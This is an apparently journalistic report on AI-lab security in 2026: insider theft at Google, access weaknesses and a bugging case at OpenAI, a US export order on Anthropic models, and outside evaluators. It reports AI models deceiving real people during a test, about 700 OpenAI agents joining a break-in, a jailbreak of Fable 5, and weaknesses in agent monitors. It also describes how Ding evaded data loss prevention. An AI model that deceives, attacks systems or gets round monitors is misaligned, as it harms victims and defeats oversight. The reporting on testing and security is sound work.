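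US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester questioned Meta about what a lab remains responsible for when a contractor runs the test. Blunt Rochester (2026) asked who at Meta may approve a model with reduced safeguards, whether Meta's staff had monitored the tests in real time, and how Meta notifies an organisation after a Meta model breaks into its systems. Attributing the incidents to a misconfiguration by Irregular does not answer these questions. Blunt Rochester requested answers by 7 September.

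There is also no settled norm for public disclosure, and none of Anthropic's four practices requires it. AISI published its report a week after discovering its incident, while Google said nothing in public for about seven weeks. The victims of Google's incident knew about it, so the silence probably did them little harm, but it gave other labs and testers less reason to see the fault as industry-wide.

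### What the conditions cost independent testing

A test without internet access may make a model look safer than it is. Real attackers look up their targets and download tools, and Irregular argues that a scenario is less realistic if the model can't do the same. If a model fails a test offline that it would have passed online, and a lab releases it because of that result, the public bears the risk. AISI is therefore building finer controls that allow some traffic, though it will now require a justification for internet access in each case.

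Monitoring also takes staff time. Irregular says that its logs are full of behaviour that looks like an attack, because the task is to attack, and that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations went wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that a monitor catches 99% of real oversteps and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary runs. In 10,000 runs with one overstep, it would raise about 100 false alarms for a single real one. If each alarm takes half an hour to check, reviewing them all would take about 50 hours, which would require three to four people working full days to meet a deadline of 48 to 72 hours.

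This defence is good for tests that need the internet, but weaker for those in which Irregular's clients believed the environment was sealed. In those tests there should be no traffic to any outside address except the model's own interface, so the tester only has to look for that traffic and doesn't have to tell a permitted attack from a forbidden one.

A firm that has raised $80 million can hire people to meet these conditions, but a university group may not be able to. If the conditions drive out smaller testers, labs will depend even more on the few that remain. One mistake at Irregular has already affected four labs. Sharing a tester did have the benefit that, once Anthropic had reported the fault, Irregular could check its other clients' tests for the same problem and warn them, which four separate firms might not have done.

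Restrictions on testing also make outside assessors less independent. Outside assessors are useful partly because they choose their own methods, and a lab that decides when they may use the internet has some control over what they can find. Such restrictions could prevent findings like AISI's. AISI left a model free to deceive real people, and so discovered that it would do this to finish a task. Under Anthropic's new conditions, the monitor would ideally have ended the run first.

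Testing for this behaviour doesn't require exposing the public to it. Anthropic has since studied similar behaviour in simulations where a second model generates the outside world's responses, so nothing the tested model does reaches real people. An outside tester could do the same if the lab gave it a version of the model with reduced safeguards and enough time to build a convincing imitation of the internet. Two or three days before a release is probably not enough.

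## Employees with wide access: the theft at Google and the warnings at OpenAI

An employee may have access for years to the code, designs and plans behind all of a lab's models, whereas a contractor who tests a model usually works with it for a few days. Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, used such access to copy designs for the computers on which the company trains its AI. Least privilege did little to stop him, because his job required him to work with confidential information about those computers.

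### What Ding took

Ding wrote software that helped graphics chips (GPUs) run AI work efficiently in Google's data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. Prosecutors counted more than 1,000 files, up from more than 500 in the department's original *Indictment* (2024). At trial they presented evidence that he had stolen over 2,000 pages of trade secrets.

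The trade secrets covered the machines Google uses to train and run AI models, not the models' weights. They described Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, its GPU systems, a custom network card and the software that combines thousands of chips into one supercomputer. A company with these designs would still have to build or buy the hardware, but it could skip some of the years Google spent working out how to connect it.

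Less than a month after the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up, offered Ding a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. Ding was in China from late October 2022 until March 2023 and joined meetings with Rongshu's investors. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to develop software for managing large groups of AI chips. He sent Zhisuan's chat group a document that mentioned experience with Google's platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He did not tell Google about either company.

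### What Google's checks missed

Google had many of the controls that AI labs now describe, and several of them recorded what Ding was doing. The table is based on the prosecutors' account.

| Check | What happened |
|---|---|
| Only staff whose work required it could open the trade secrets | Ding's work involved Google's AI data centres |
| A data loss prevention system monitored certain transfers out of the network | Ding copied the contents into new files before uploading them |
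| Google logged employees' activity on its network | Google found the year of uploads only when it searched his history in late December 2023 |
| Employees had to scan a badge to enter | A colleague scanned Ding's badge while he was in China |
| Cameras covered most entrances | Investigators reviewed the footage about three weeks after the last scan |
| Employment terms barred competing work | Ding kept his two roles secret |

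To get past the data loss prevention system, Ding pasted data from Google's files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those. Such systems often recognise a sensitive file by its label, its type or a match with a known original, and a new PDF of pasted text may not be caught by any of these. A cap on outgoing traffic wouldn't have helped either, because a thousand files in just over 11 months is only about three a day, and documents are tiny compared with model weights.

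The badge scans took place on 4, 6 and 8 December 2023, seven months after the main uploads ended, so they hid Ding's absence rather than the copying. The colleague told Google that Ding had asked for the scans to make it look as if he was working from his office. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* describes the colleague as an intern, while the indictment uses only the word "employee".

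The scans could have exposed Ding, because Google's systems raised an "Impossible Location Signal" if someone's badge and login appeared in different places. His would have if he had logged in through a Chinese address on one of those days. Prosecutors did not mention whether the signal went off. Google also automatically restricted network access for employees travelling in China, North Korea or Iran. That rule depended on location, unlike the nationality limits that came with a US export order in June 2026.

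Google first noticed Ding because he uploaded more files to a second personal account on 2 December 2023, while he was in China. When an investigator questioned him on 8 December, Ding said he had wanted evidence of his work and did not intend to leave. He signed a statement that he had permanently deleted everything but did not mention the earlier files. A colleague scanned his badge the same day.

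Ding kept his network access for another three weeks. He booked a one-way flight to Beijing and resigned on 26 December. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* adds that he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning, so he did this after signing the statement.

On about 29 December Google learned that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. It cut off his access, locked his laptop remotely and searched his network history, which revealed the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official, told The Wire China that Ding had gone on "a marketing spree" with the technology. The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

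Google had reason to search that history on 8 December, because it had just caught Ding moving files and his signed statement relied entirely on his honesty. At that point it knew about only one set of uploads, for which Ding had given an innocent explanation, and a company can't treat every employee who saves a work sample as a spy. But searching logs it already had would have taken little effort and accused no one.

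### The conviction and the sentence

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. For the espionage counts, prosecutors had to prove that he knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported in August that the judge, Vince Chhabria, had thrown out part of the conviction. He upheld the theft counts but found too little evidence that Ding had this knowledge or intent while copying the files.

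On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six months and that the judge thought that was too low. Ding must also pay Google's parent company or other victims more than $189,000 in restitution.

Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* puts Ding's fine at $25,000, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, puts it at $2,500. Ding is appealing his conviction.

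His lawyers had argued that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Chhabria's descriptions of the theft are hard to reconcile. In August he called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, but at the sentencing he called it a "systematic, brazen effort". If the August description is fair, Google's controls look worse, because a disorganised thief went undiscovered for 19 months after his first upload.

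### Open channels and closed projects at OpenAI

In 2023 an outsider hacked into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4. OpenAI said the hacker had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. If so, staff were discussing details of GPT-4 where every colleague, and anyone with a colleague's login, could read them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI later dismissed, sent some board members a memo that year warning that China could infiltrate the company.

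By 2025 OpenAI had restricted access to some of its work. The Financial Times reported that sensitive projects were kept in compartments, or "tents", and a person familiar with them told the newspaper that "you either had everything or nothing". The newspaper also described fingerprint scanners at some doors and a network that blocked unapproved outside connections.

The remark points to a weakness in the design. If a compartment doesn't allow partial access, an engineer who needs a single component has to get access to the whole project or do without that component. Managers under pressure to ship a model will tend to grant the access, and over time more people will have access to the whole project when they need only a small part of it.

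In November 2026 NDTV carried a Reuters investigation that drew on five people familiar with OpenAI's practices. They said the company kept most of its code in a single repository, known as a monorepo. Anyone who could access the code could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on Slack and on GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code.

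One ordinary reason to use a monorepo is that an engineer who changes a shared component can find every program that depends on it and fix them all at once. But a tent does little to protect a project if people outside the tent can read the repository that holds the project's code.

OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the monorepo does not contain all of its code or critical details of its models, including the weights. This doesn't contradict the five people, who were talking about sensitive projects, not the most sensitive ones. OpenAI's reply is reassuring about theft of a finished model, but less so about theft of the methods used to build one, because it said only that "much" of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories.

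In July 2026 outsiders got into OpenAI's monorepo. The security firm Hacktron AI said three of its researchers had used an Anthropic model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and, from there, had reached some of the company's internal systems. OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps to make similar attacks less likely. An intruder with an employee's account can reach whatever that employee can, so giving staff broad access also makes a stolen account more valuable.

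### Years of staff warnings

OpenAI's employees had been raising security concerns since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. They took them to top leaders and the board, while Google's raters had far less access to anyone who could act on a complaint. According to the five people, some staff were left thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

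One of their complaints was about internal tools. Three people said that OpenAI hadn't regularly reviewed the security of tools such as its sandboxes, closed environments where researchers stress-test new models. Employees often modified these tools for their own work, and no one consistently checked the changes for security problems. No one has shown that an unreviewed change led to the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, but the warnings were about the type of system that failed.

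The sources are anonymous, and people who leave a company unhappy about its security are more likely to talk to a reporter. OpenAI's spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. OpenAI also says it now reviews its internal tools regularly, under a security chief who joined in October 2024. It did not say what it had done about particular warnings at the time, so it is hard to tell whether leaders rejected them, were slow to accept them, or fixed some of the problems without telling the people who had complained.

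### The charge against Abdulrahman Alfozan

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI staff found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and encrypted its contents. On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had joined OpenAI in July 2025. The company has fired him. He has pleaded not guilty, and the following account of his conduct is what prosecutors allege unless otherwise noted.

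According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), the recorder had been there since about 28 September. Alfozan had no authority to enter the room or attend meetings there, but cameras elsewhere in the office showed him nearby on several dates. The room had no camera at the time. OpenAI then installed one, which filmed him looking behind the television on 5 October, according to AP's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026). Security staff found a second, similar recorder in his bag at around the same time.

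Investigators also cite a chatbot account associated with his wife, which shared several identifiers with his own account. ANI's *FBI arrests Saudi National for allegedly installing hidden audio recorder* describes prompts from that account about building, hiding and remotely operating a recorder. Some of the prompts mentioned the unique network address of the device that OpenAI found.

In November, prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, including dozens of recordings made at OpenAI throughout September, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). Many captured discussions of what "may be trade secrets", and he appeared to have uploaded some to Dropbox. If the dates are right, the recording began weeks before 28 September, so finding the device within two days of its installation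 was less of a success than it first seemed.

Prosecutors say Alfozan was in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government during this period. His lawyers deny that he was stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia and describe him as an overly curious tinkerer. The indictment of 27 October charges him only with intercepting oral communications, not espionage or trade-secret theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026). On 24 November a magistrate judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond over the prosecutors' objections, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

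OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, which is consistent with its claim that it guards those more closely. But executives discuss many projects in one room, so a recorder there could pick up information from several compartments without anyone opening a restricted file.

### How AI search tools change broad access

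Before the recorder was found, Alfozan allegedly used an internal AI tool to ask about building addresses, meeting rooms and their capacities, calendars, executives' whereabouts, and meetings with outside partners. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, citing the Financial Times, identifies the tool as Codex, OpenAI's coding and productivity agent. It reports that he repeatedly asked about meetings with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, and with the Saudi communications ministry. After ministry officials visited on 9 September, he allegedly looked for "internal context" on the meeting, such as Slack messages.

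Companies have long left documents open to all staff, partly because few people would ever find them. Suppose an employee has permission to open 100,000 internal documents and needs two minutes to skim each. Skimming them all would take about 3,300 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work. An AI tool that has indexed the same documents can answer a question about them in seconds, so the employee can now make use of all of them without any change in permissions.

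The same applies to code. OpenAI's monorepo was complicated, which may once have deterred some would-be thieves, but an AI agent can search it and explain what it finds.

These tools can also combine facts that are harmless separately. For example, a calendar might show that a minister is visiting on Wednesday, a staff message might mention that the chief executive will host the meeting, and a room directory might list only one room on the chief executive's floor with enough seats. An employee with a good reason to see each of these may have no reason to know where the meeting will be. Permissions for individual documents don't prevent this, because no single document contains the sensitive fact.

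A lab can limit the problem by removing old permissions before it connects a search tool to its files, and by letting the tool search only what the employee's current project requires. The lab also has to make sure the tool doesn't have broader permissions than the person using it, or the tool may answer from documents that person couldn't open.

Search tools also help investigators, because typed questions show what an employee wanted to know, while the log of Ding's uploads showed only that files had moved. It is harder to use such questions to catch someone in advance, since an engineer who asks, for example, which rooms seat twelve people is usually planning a meeting. OpenAI appears to have found the recorder through a routine check of the room rather than through Alfozan's alleged queries.

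### What labs changed in 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, made the change and has since taken charge of securing the company's internal systems. After Reuters asked for comment, OpenAI announced that it was planning its "next internal security sprint". A sprint can fix a backlog of known faults, but someone still has to review new permissions after the engineers return to their usual work.

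Besides cutting its staff's standing access, Anthropic reported in August that it now blocked outbound network traffic by default, as OpenAI had done by 2025. Allowing all traffic except to known bad addresses fails whenever a thief uses a new one. Anthropic's systems still had weaknesses in October, when the start-up Cathedral Systems said it had hacked them and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data accessed included some business contacts and basic user account records.

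A default block might not have stopped Ding. He uploaded files to Google Cloud, which Google's own staff use for work, so the network would have had to distinguish his personal account from a company one. A default block also doesn't cover a recorder that connects through someone's phone. Cutting standing access would probably have helped more in Ding's case, because he would have had to keep requesting files as his projects changed, and someone might have asked why an engineer who writes GPU software wanted chip designs.

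Neither company has published how many employees lost access or what they lost access to, so outsiders cannot tell whether the typical engineer at either lab can now see much less than a year ago.

### Open research or compartments?

OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open research culture to attract staff and encourage the exchange of ideas that can lead to breakthroughs. Many of their researchers come from academia, where people discuss unfinished work freely. The labs' reasoning is plausible, but there is little public evidence of how many discoveries narrower access would have prevented.

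The evidence for compartments comes from actual breaches, though it is uneven.

| Case | What gave access | Would compartments have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Ding at Google | Permissions that came with his job | Partly, by limiting which designs he could open |
| The 2023 intruder at OpenAI | Slack channels open to all staff | Yes, if details of GPT-4 had been in closed channels |
| Hacktron at OpenAI | Employees' accounts | Yes, by limiting each account to its owner's projects |
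| Alfozan at OpenAI (alleged) | Internal documents and a room he could enter | Partly, by hiding details of meetings but not the talk in the room |

Compartments would have helped most against outsiders who got in through employees' accounts. They do less against someone like Ding, who belongs in the compartment. To detect misuse by such people, a lab depends on logs that someone reads.

Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, argued that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so intense. Restricting access may take up less of engineers' time than this suggests. If each engineer asked for extra access twice a week and lost half an hour each time, they would lose 2.5% of a 40-hour week. A lab could reduce this by approving routine requests automatically and keeping a record. The estimate leaves out the loss when engineers never ask for access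 because they don't know another team has already solved their problem, which could be larger.

A stronger argument for openness is that it lets staff notice hazards. OpenAI's employees could warn that the monorepo exposed too much because they could see it, and people who modified the sandboxes knew that no one was checking the changes.

This is a reason to divide the code by what a thief could do with it. Training methods and chip designs are valuable to a competitor, and few employees outside the teams that work on them need the details. The code for test environments is less useful for building a rival model, although an attacker could search it for weaknesses. A lab has good reason to let many of its engineers read that code but only a few change it, with a security review of each change.

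## The June 2026 export order and Anthropic's foreign employees

Labs mostly decide for themselves which employees may open which files. Under US law, access to technology that could help a foreign military also depends on an employee's citizenship. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used that law to restrict two of Anthropic's models, and the company's foreign employees lost access along with its customers.

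### The deemed-export rule

US export controls cover know-how as well as goods. If an engineer in Texas explains infrared-camera technology to a Chinese colleague in the same office, the law may treat this as sending the technology to China. Lawyers call this a deemed export because nothing has left the country. The New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export* gives the camera example.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system. Its *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) explain that a company can release technology by discussing it, sharing a document or letting someone see equipment in a way that reveals how it works. In its *Deemed Export FAQs*, BIS argues that no way of disclosing design know-how is more effective than working side by side in a laboratory.

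A company needs a licence to share controlled technology or source code with a foreign person only if it would need one to send the same material to that person's country. It may therefore be able to show a British engineer something that it can't show a Chinese engineer without a licence. US citizens, green card holders, refugees and people with asylum don't count as foreign persons. A foreign person's country is the one where they most recently gained citizenship or permanent residency, so an Indian engineer who has settled permanently in Britain counts as British. The rule doesn't restrict hiring or cover published research.

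Military technology comes under a stricter set of rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Under ITAR, a disclosure counts as an export to every country where the recipient holds or has ever held citizenship, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*. Someone who gave up Chinese citizenship to become British is therefore treated as British under the Commerce rules, but as both British and Chinese under ITAR.

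### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations for cyber defence. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence before releasing either model to any destination worldwide or to any "foreign person". He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a copy of a Bloomberg report.

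The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor, and added in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models had found the same ones in its tests.

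Anthropic suspended both models for all users because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. This explains why it cut off customers, but it is less convincing for employees, because US employers must check that their staff may work in the country. Anthropic could presumably have sorted its employees by nationality within days. It does not appear to have said whether its American staff kept using the models internally.

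Anthropic may also have read the order too broadly. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described a ban on access by "any foreign national", including employees, but "foreign person" normally excludes green-card holders. If Lutnick used "foreign person" in its usual sense, a Canadian researcher with a green card could have kept working with Mythos 5. Anthropic had little time to consider the difference because, according to NDTV, the White House gave it less than 90 minutes to remove the models.

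The order went well beyond the ordinary deemed-export rule. It made no distinction between countries, so a Canadian without a green card needed the same licence as a Russian, even though the military-intelligence provision that Lutnick cited applies to specific countries. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although such a user receives neither the model's source code nor its weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. A bill in Congress would give BIS power over remote access, so its sponsors apparently thought that BIS lacked that power.

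Commerce issued the order as an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence. Commerce has regularly sent such letters to chip exporters about particular buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. A customer with employees in Canada sued, but Commerce lifted the controls before the court ruled.

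It did so in stages. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) first reported the partial exemption of 26 June.

| From | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Licence needed for every foreign person | Licence needed for every foreign person |
| 26 June | No licence needed for Anthropic's foreign employees, or for more than 100 US institutions and theirs | No change |
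| 30 June | Controls lifted | Controls lifted |

For four days, Anthropic's foreign employees could lawfully use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, but not the version with more. Commerce presumably gave priority to the organisations that needed Mythos 5 to defend their systems. Still, it would hardly have exempted these employees for the more dangerous version if it had thought they were the main risk.

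### The effect on staff and safety work

Nearly a week after the order, many employees still didn't know the reason for it, according to NDTV's summary of a New York Times report. Managers had changed their explanation several times. Some staff heard that foreign companies might gain access to the models, and others heard that someone had discovered a serious vulnerability. "Does anyone know what to believe?" one asked. The messages that NDTV quotes are about customers and the company's future, not about foreign colleagues who could no longer do their jobs.

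Anthropic has not published how many employees lost access or which projects stopped. Some safety work continued. Technical staff met government officials almost daily, and by 30 June the company had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases. But read literally, the order would have barred any foreign employee on that project from trying the filter on Fable 5 without a licence. They could have worked on the filter's code or tested the filter with an older model, but that is slower and less convincing.

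The order also applied to safety testers abroad. The UK AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and its staff in Britain would have needed a licence to continue. The order, which responded to a weakness in a safeguard, therefore restricted some of the people best placed to find other weaknesses.

Anthropic's customers had a similar problem with their own foreign staff. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that a company could make a deemed export without anyone logging in to Anthropic's model, for example if an internal coding tool automatically sent the model a foreign contractor's request.

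### How many researchers are foreign nationals?

About 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated in July 2023, according to an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, cited in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. The labs don't publish their own figures. The article also cites MacroPolo's count of authors at leading AI conferences, in which 38% had earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier.

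Neither figure measures the share of frontier researchers who are foreign nationals. The 70% includes people who have since become US citizens and Americans who studied abroad. If half of that group held citizenship or a green card, the deemed-export rule would apply to about 35% of leading researchers. The 50% share is an assumption, but any plausible value leaves a lab with many people to replace if they all lost access at once. If similar restrictions applied to every lab, labs could apply for licences, but their work would then depend on how quickly Commerce granted them. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* goes too far in arguing that such restrictions could make it illegal to develop frontier models at all.

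### A control plan for one evaluator

Defence contractors, chip makers, aerospace firms and universities have employed foreigners at sites with controlled technology for decades. They use a technology control plan, which sets out in writing who may see what and under which conditions. BIS requires a plan with every deemed-export licence application and looks for management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation.

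Just Security recommends that frontier labs adopt such plans too. Even when no order covers a model, its answers may contain controlled technology, especially if someone is testing it for dangerous knowledge. Suppose a lab employs a French biologist on a work visa to find out whether an unreleased model could help someone make a biological weapon. A plan for her job might look like this:

| Part of the plan | What the lab would do |
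|---|---|
| Management | Name one manager who approves her access and can stop the test |
| Screening | Check her immigration status, government watch lists, and her travel, business and official contacts in countries of concern |
| Access list | Let her question the model about biology, but not copy its weights or join the cyber tests |
| Physical separation | Keep test sessions and discussions of the results in a room that only the biology team can enter |
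| Computer separation | Run the model on a separate system that records every prompt and answer |
| Training | Teach her to stop, save the record and call the compliance team if an answer looks controlled |
| Self-audit | Have someone outside her team read a sample of the records and close her access when the test ends |

The main difference from a chip factory is that an AI lab has to record the model's answers. A chip maker can log who opened a stored design, but a model can produce controlled information that was never in a file. The record of a successful biological test is itself dangerous, so the lab has to guard it at least as carefully as it guards the model.

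If the biologist's work required a licence, the lab would have to apply for her individually, with her passport, her visa and a résumé that explains every gap in her education and employment. She could not have access to the controlled work while she waited. BIS's policy is to approve an application if it sees no unacceptable risk of diversion and the employer accepts its conditions, which usually include a yearly report on her status. But a slow application could take longer than the test, since a lab may announce a model within weeks of giving it to its staff.

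Nationals of partner countries can receive some controlled technology without a licence, but no comparable exception exists for Chinese nationals. Complying with ITAR is harder, because US policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals and a lab can't always predict whether a model's answer will fall under ITAR. Just Security concludes that labs would probably have to exclude some employees from tests designed to draw out weapons information, but not from using models in general. A lab would lose some of its testers, but most of its researchers could keep working.

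### Vetting by role or by nationality

The case for vetting by role is that the damage people can do depends on what they can access, so labs should spend most of their effort on those who could cause the most harm. Under Just Security's proposal, labs would check most staff only for immigration status and against watch lists. They would also review the foreign contacts of people who query unreleased models or test them for biological or cyber risks. The few who can move model weights or disable safeguards would face the closest scrutiny, including continuous checks.

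California law makes counterintelligence screening of job candidates difficult. An employer in the state that pays an outside firm to investigate a candidate must tell the candidate what the investigation covers, get written permission and offer a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate".

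A week before the federal government wrote to Anthropic, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed defence, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with willing AI companies within 120 days. These partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting". Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the lab only a recommendation. That would protect sources, but a researcher whom an agency had confused with someone else might never find out why they lost access. The government would need to let them appeal to a reviewer who can read the file.

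Supporters of limits by nationality want a faster, simpler approach. Administration officials had floated barring foreign employees from frontier models altogether, but dropped the idea from a June executive order after the industry objected, according to Just Security's account of reporting by The Information. In October Amy Kremer, chair of the advocacy group Humans First, called inadequate oversight of AI companies and their foreign staff a national security threat (Casiano, 2026, *Unvetted foreign workers at AI firms raise national security alarms, advocates warn*). She has a point that spies don't need to steal a whole model, since information about a lab's plans and partners is valuable too. A hostile government can also pressure its citizens through relatives at home, and a lab can check employees' nationality much faster than it can assess their loyalties.

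But nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse their access. Abdulrahman Alfozan, whom prosecutors accuse of bugging OpenAI, is a lawful permanent resident, according to Mint's *AI national security threat*, so the deemed-export rule would not have restricted what OpenAI showed him. Extending the limits to permanent residents would cover people like him, but it would also exclude far more researchers. Some of them might go to work for China, which already recruits foreign scientists through state programmes.

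A lab could reject both approaches and rely on controls that apply to everyone, such as two-person approval for access to the weights. These controls also work against disloyal Americans, but they work less well when the job requires someone to see the secret, so some vetting is hard to avoid for the most sensitive roles. Labs are already building their own expertise. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes recruitment from US agencies, including OpenAI's reported hiring from the CIA.

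Any vetting could also discourage safety warnings. A deemed-export licence is valid only while the employee has a valid visa and permission to work, so a foreign researcher who falls out with a manager may already risk more than an American colleague. If their access also depended on a confidential recommendation, they might reasonably keep quiet about a hazard. A lab could reduce that risk by keeping safety complaints out of vetting files and letting someone outside the employee's chain of command review any loss of access.

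### After the order

When Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees on 26 June, he reserved the right to revise the licence requirements if circumstances changed, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, faster reports of jailbreaks and more joint research, but it made no promise about vetting its staff.

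The presidential memorandum's 120-day period ended in early October. Neither the government nor any lab appears to have announced a vetting scheme since then, and no later order on labs' foreign employees appears to have become public by the end of November 2026. Labs therefore still have no published rule for when a foreign employee needs a licence to use an unreleased model.

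## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2026 Anthropic cut its own staff's access to sensitive systems but gave six people from another organisation laptops, office space and access to its internal tools. OpenAI has also hosted embedded evaluators, on stricter terms. Testers who work outside a lab usually get a model shortly before release, so they learn little about how it behaved in training or what it does on the lab's own network.

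### What outside testers could see in 2025

In 2025 most outside testers worked remotely for a few weeks, and the lab reviewed what they planned to publish. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI listed METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the US and UK safety institutes as testers of its o3 model. They received early checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training) and release candidates. For GPT-5, OpenAI asked outside groups to assess abilities such as deception, cyberattacks and working alone on long tasks, and let them use their own methods.

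METR also reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic supplied internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees, according to METR (2025). This gave METR evidence that testing a model could not provide. But an outside reviewer can ask only for documents they know about, and the lab chooses whom they interview.

Access to models widened in early 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR could also read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

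### Three visits in 2026

In the spring, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the systems that monitor and secure its internal AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. METR reported on 26 March that the employee had found several new weaknesses. Customers never encounter most of these systems, so a tester has to work inside the company to examine them.

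OpenAI's first outside evaluators came because of the July break-in at Hugging Face. In its August report on the break-in, METR counted about 1,200 OpenAI agents, about 700 of which joined the attack. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, investigated at OpenAI's office. OpenAI gave them two days on site and then invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

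The investigators had six days to examine more than 70,000 messages and files exchanged by the agents under study. Three people reading for eight hours a day would have had about seven seconds for each. The investigators therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the output of this analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Mother Jones calls the result "not exactly a complete study". Its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the criticism rests on limits that the investigators reported themselves.

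METR and Redwood also each sent one researcher to test how OpenAI monitors its internal agents. The researchers worked there from 21 July to 11 August and had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, according to CNA, a Singaporean news outlet. Both were accompanied on site, and the devices OpenAI lent them never left the premises.

METR and Redwood also found weaknesses in the monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they said in October that they had not verified the fixes. This is a common drawback of short visits, because the lab makes most of the repairs after the testers leave. Evaluators who stay can test the fixes by trying the same attacks again.

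### The September pledge

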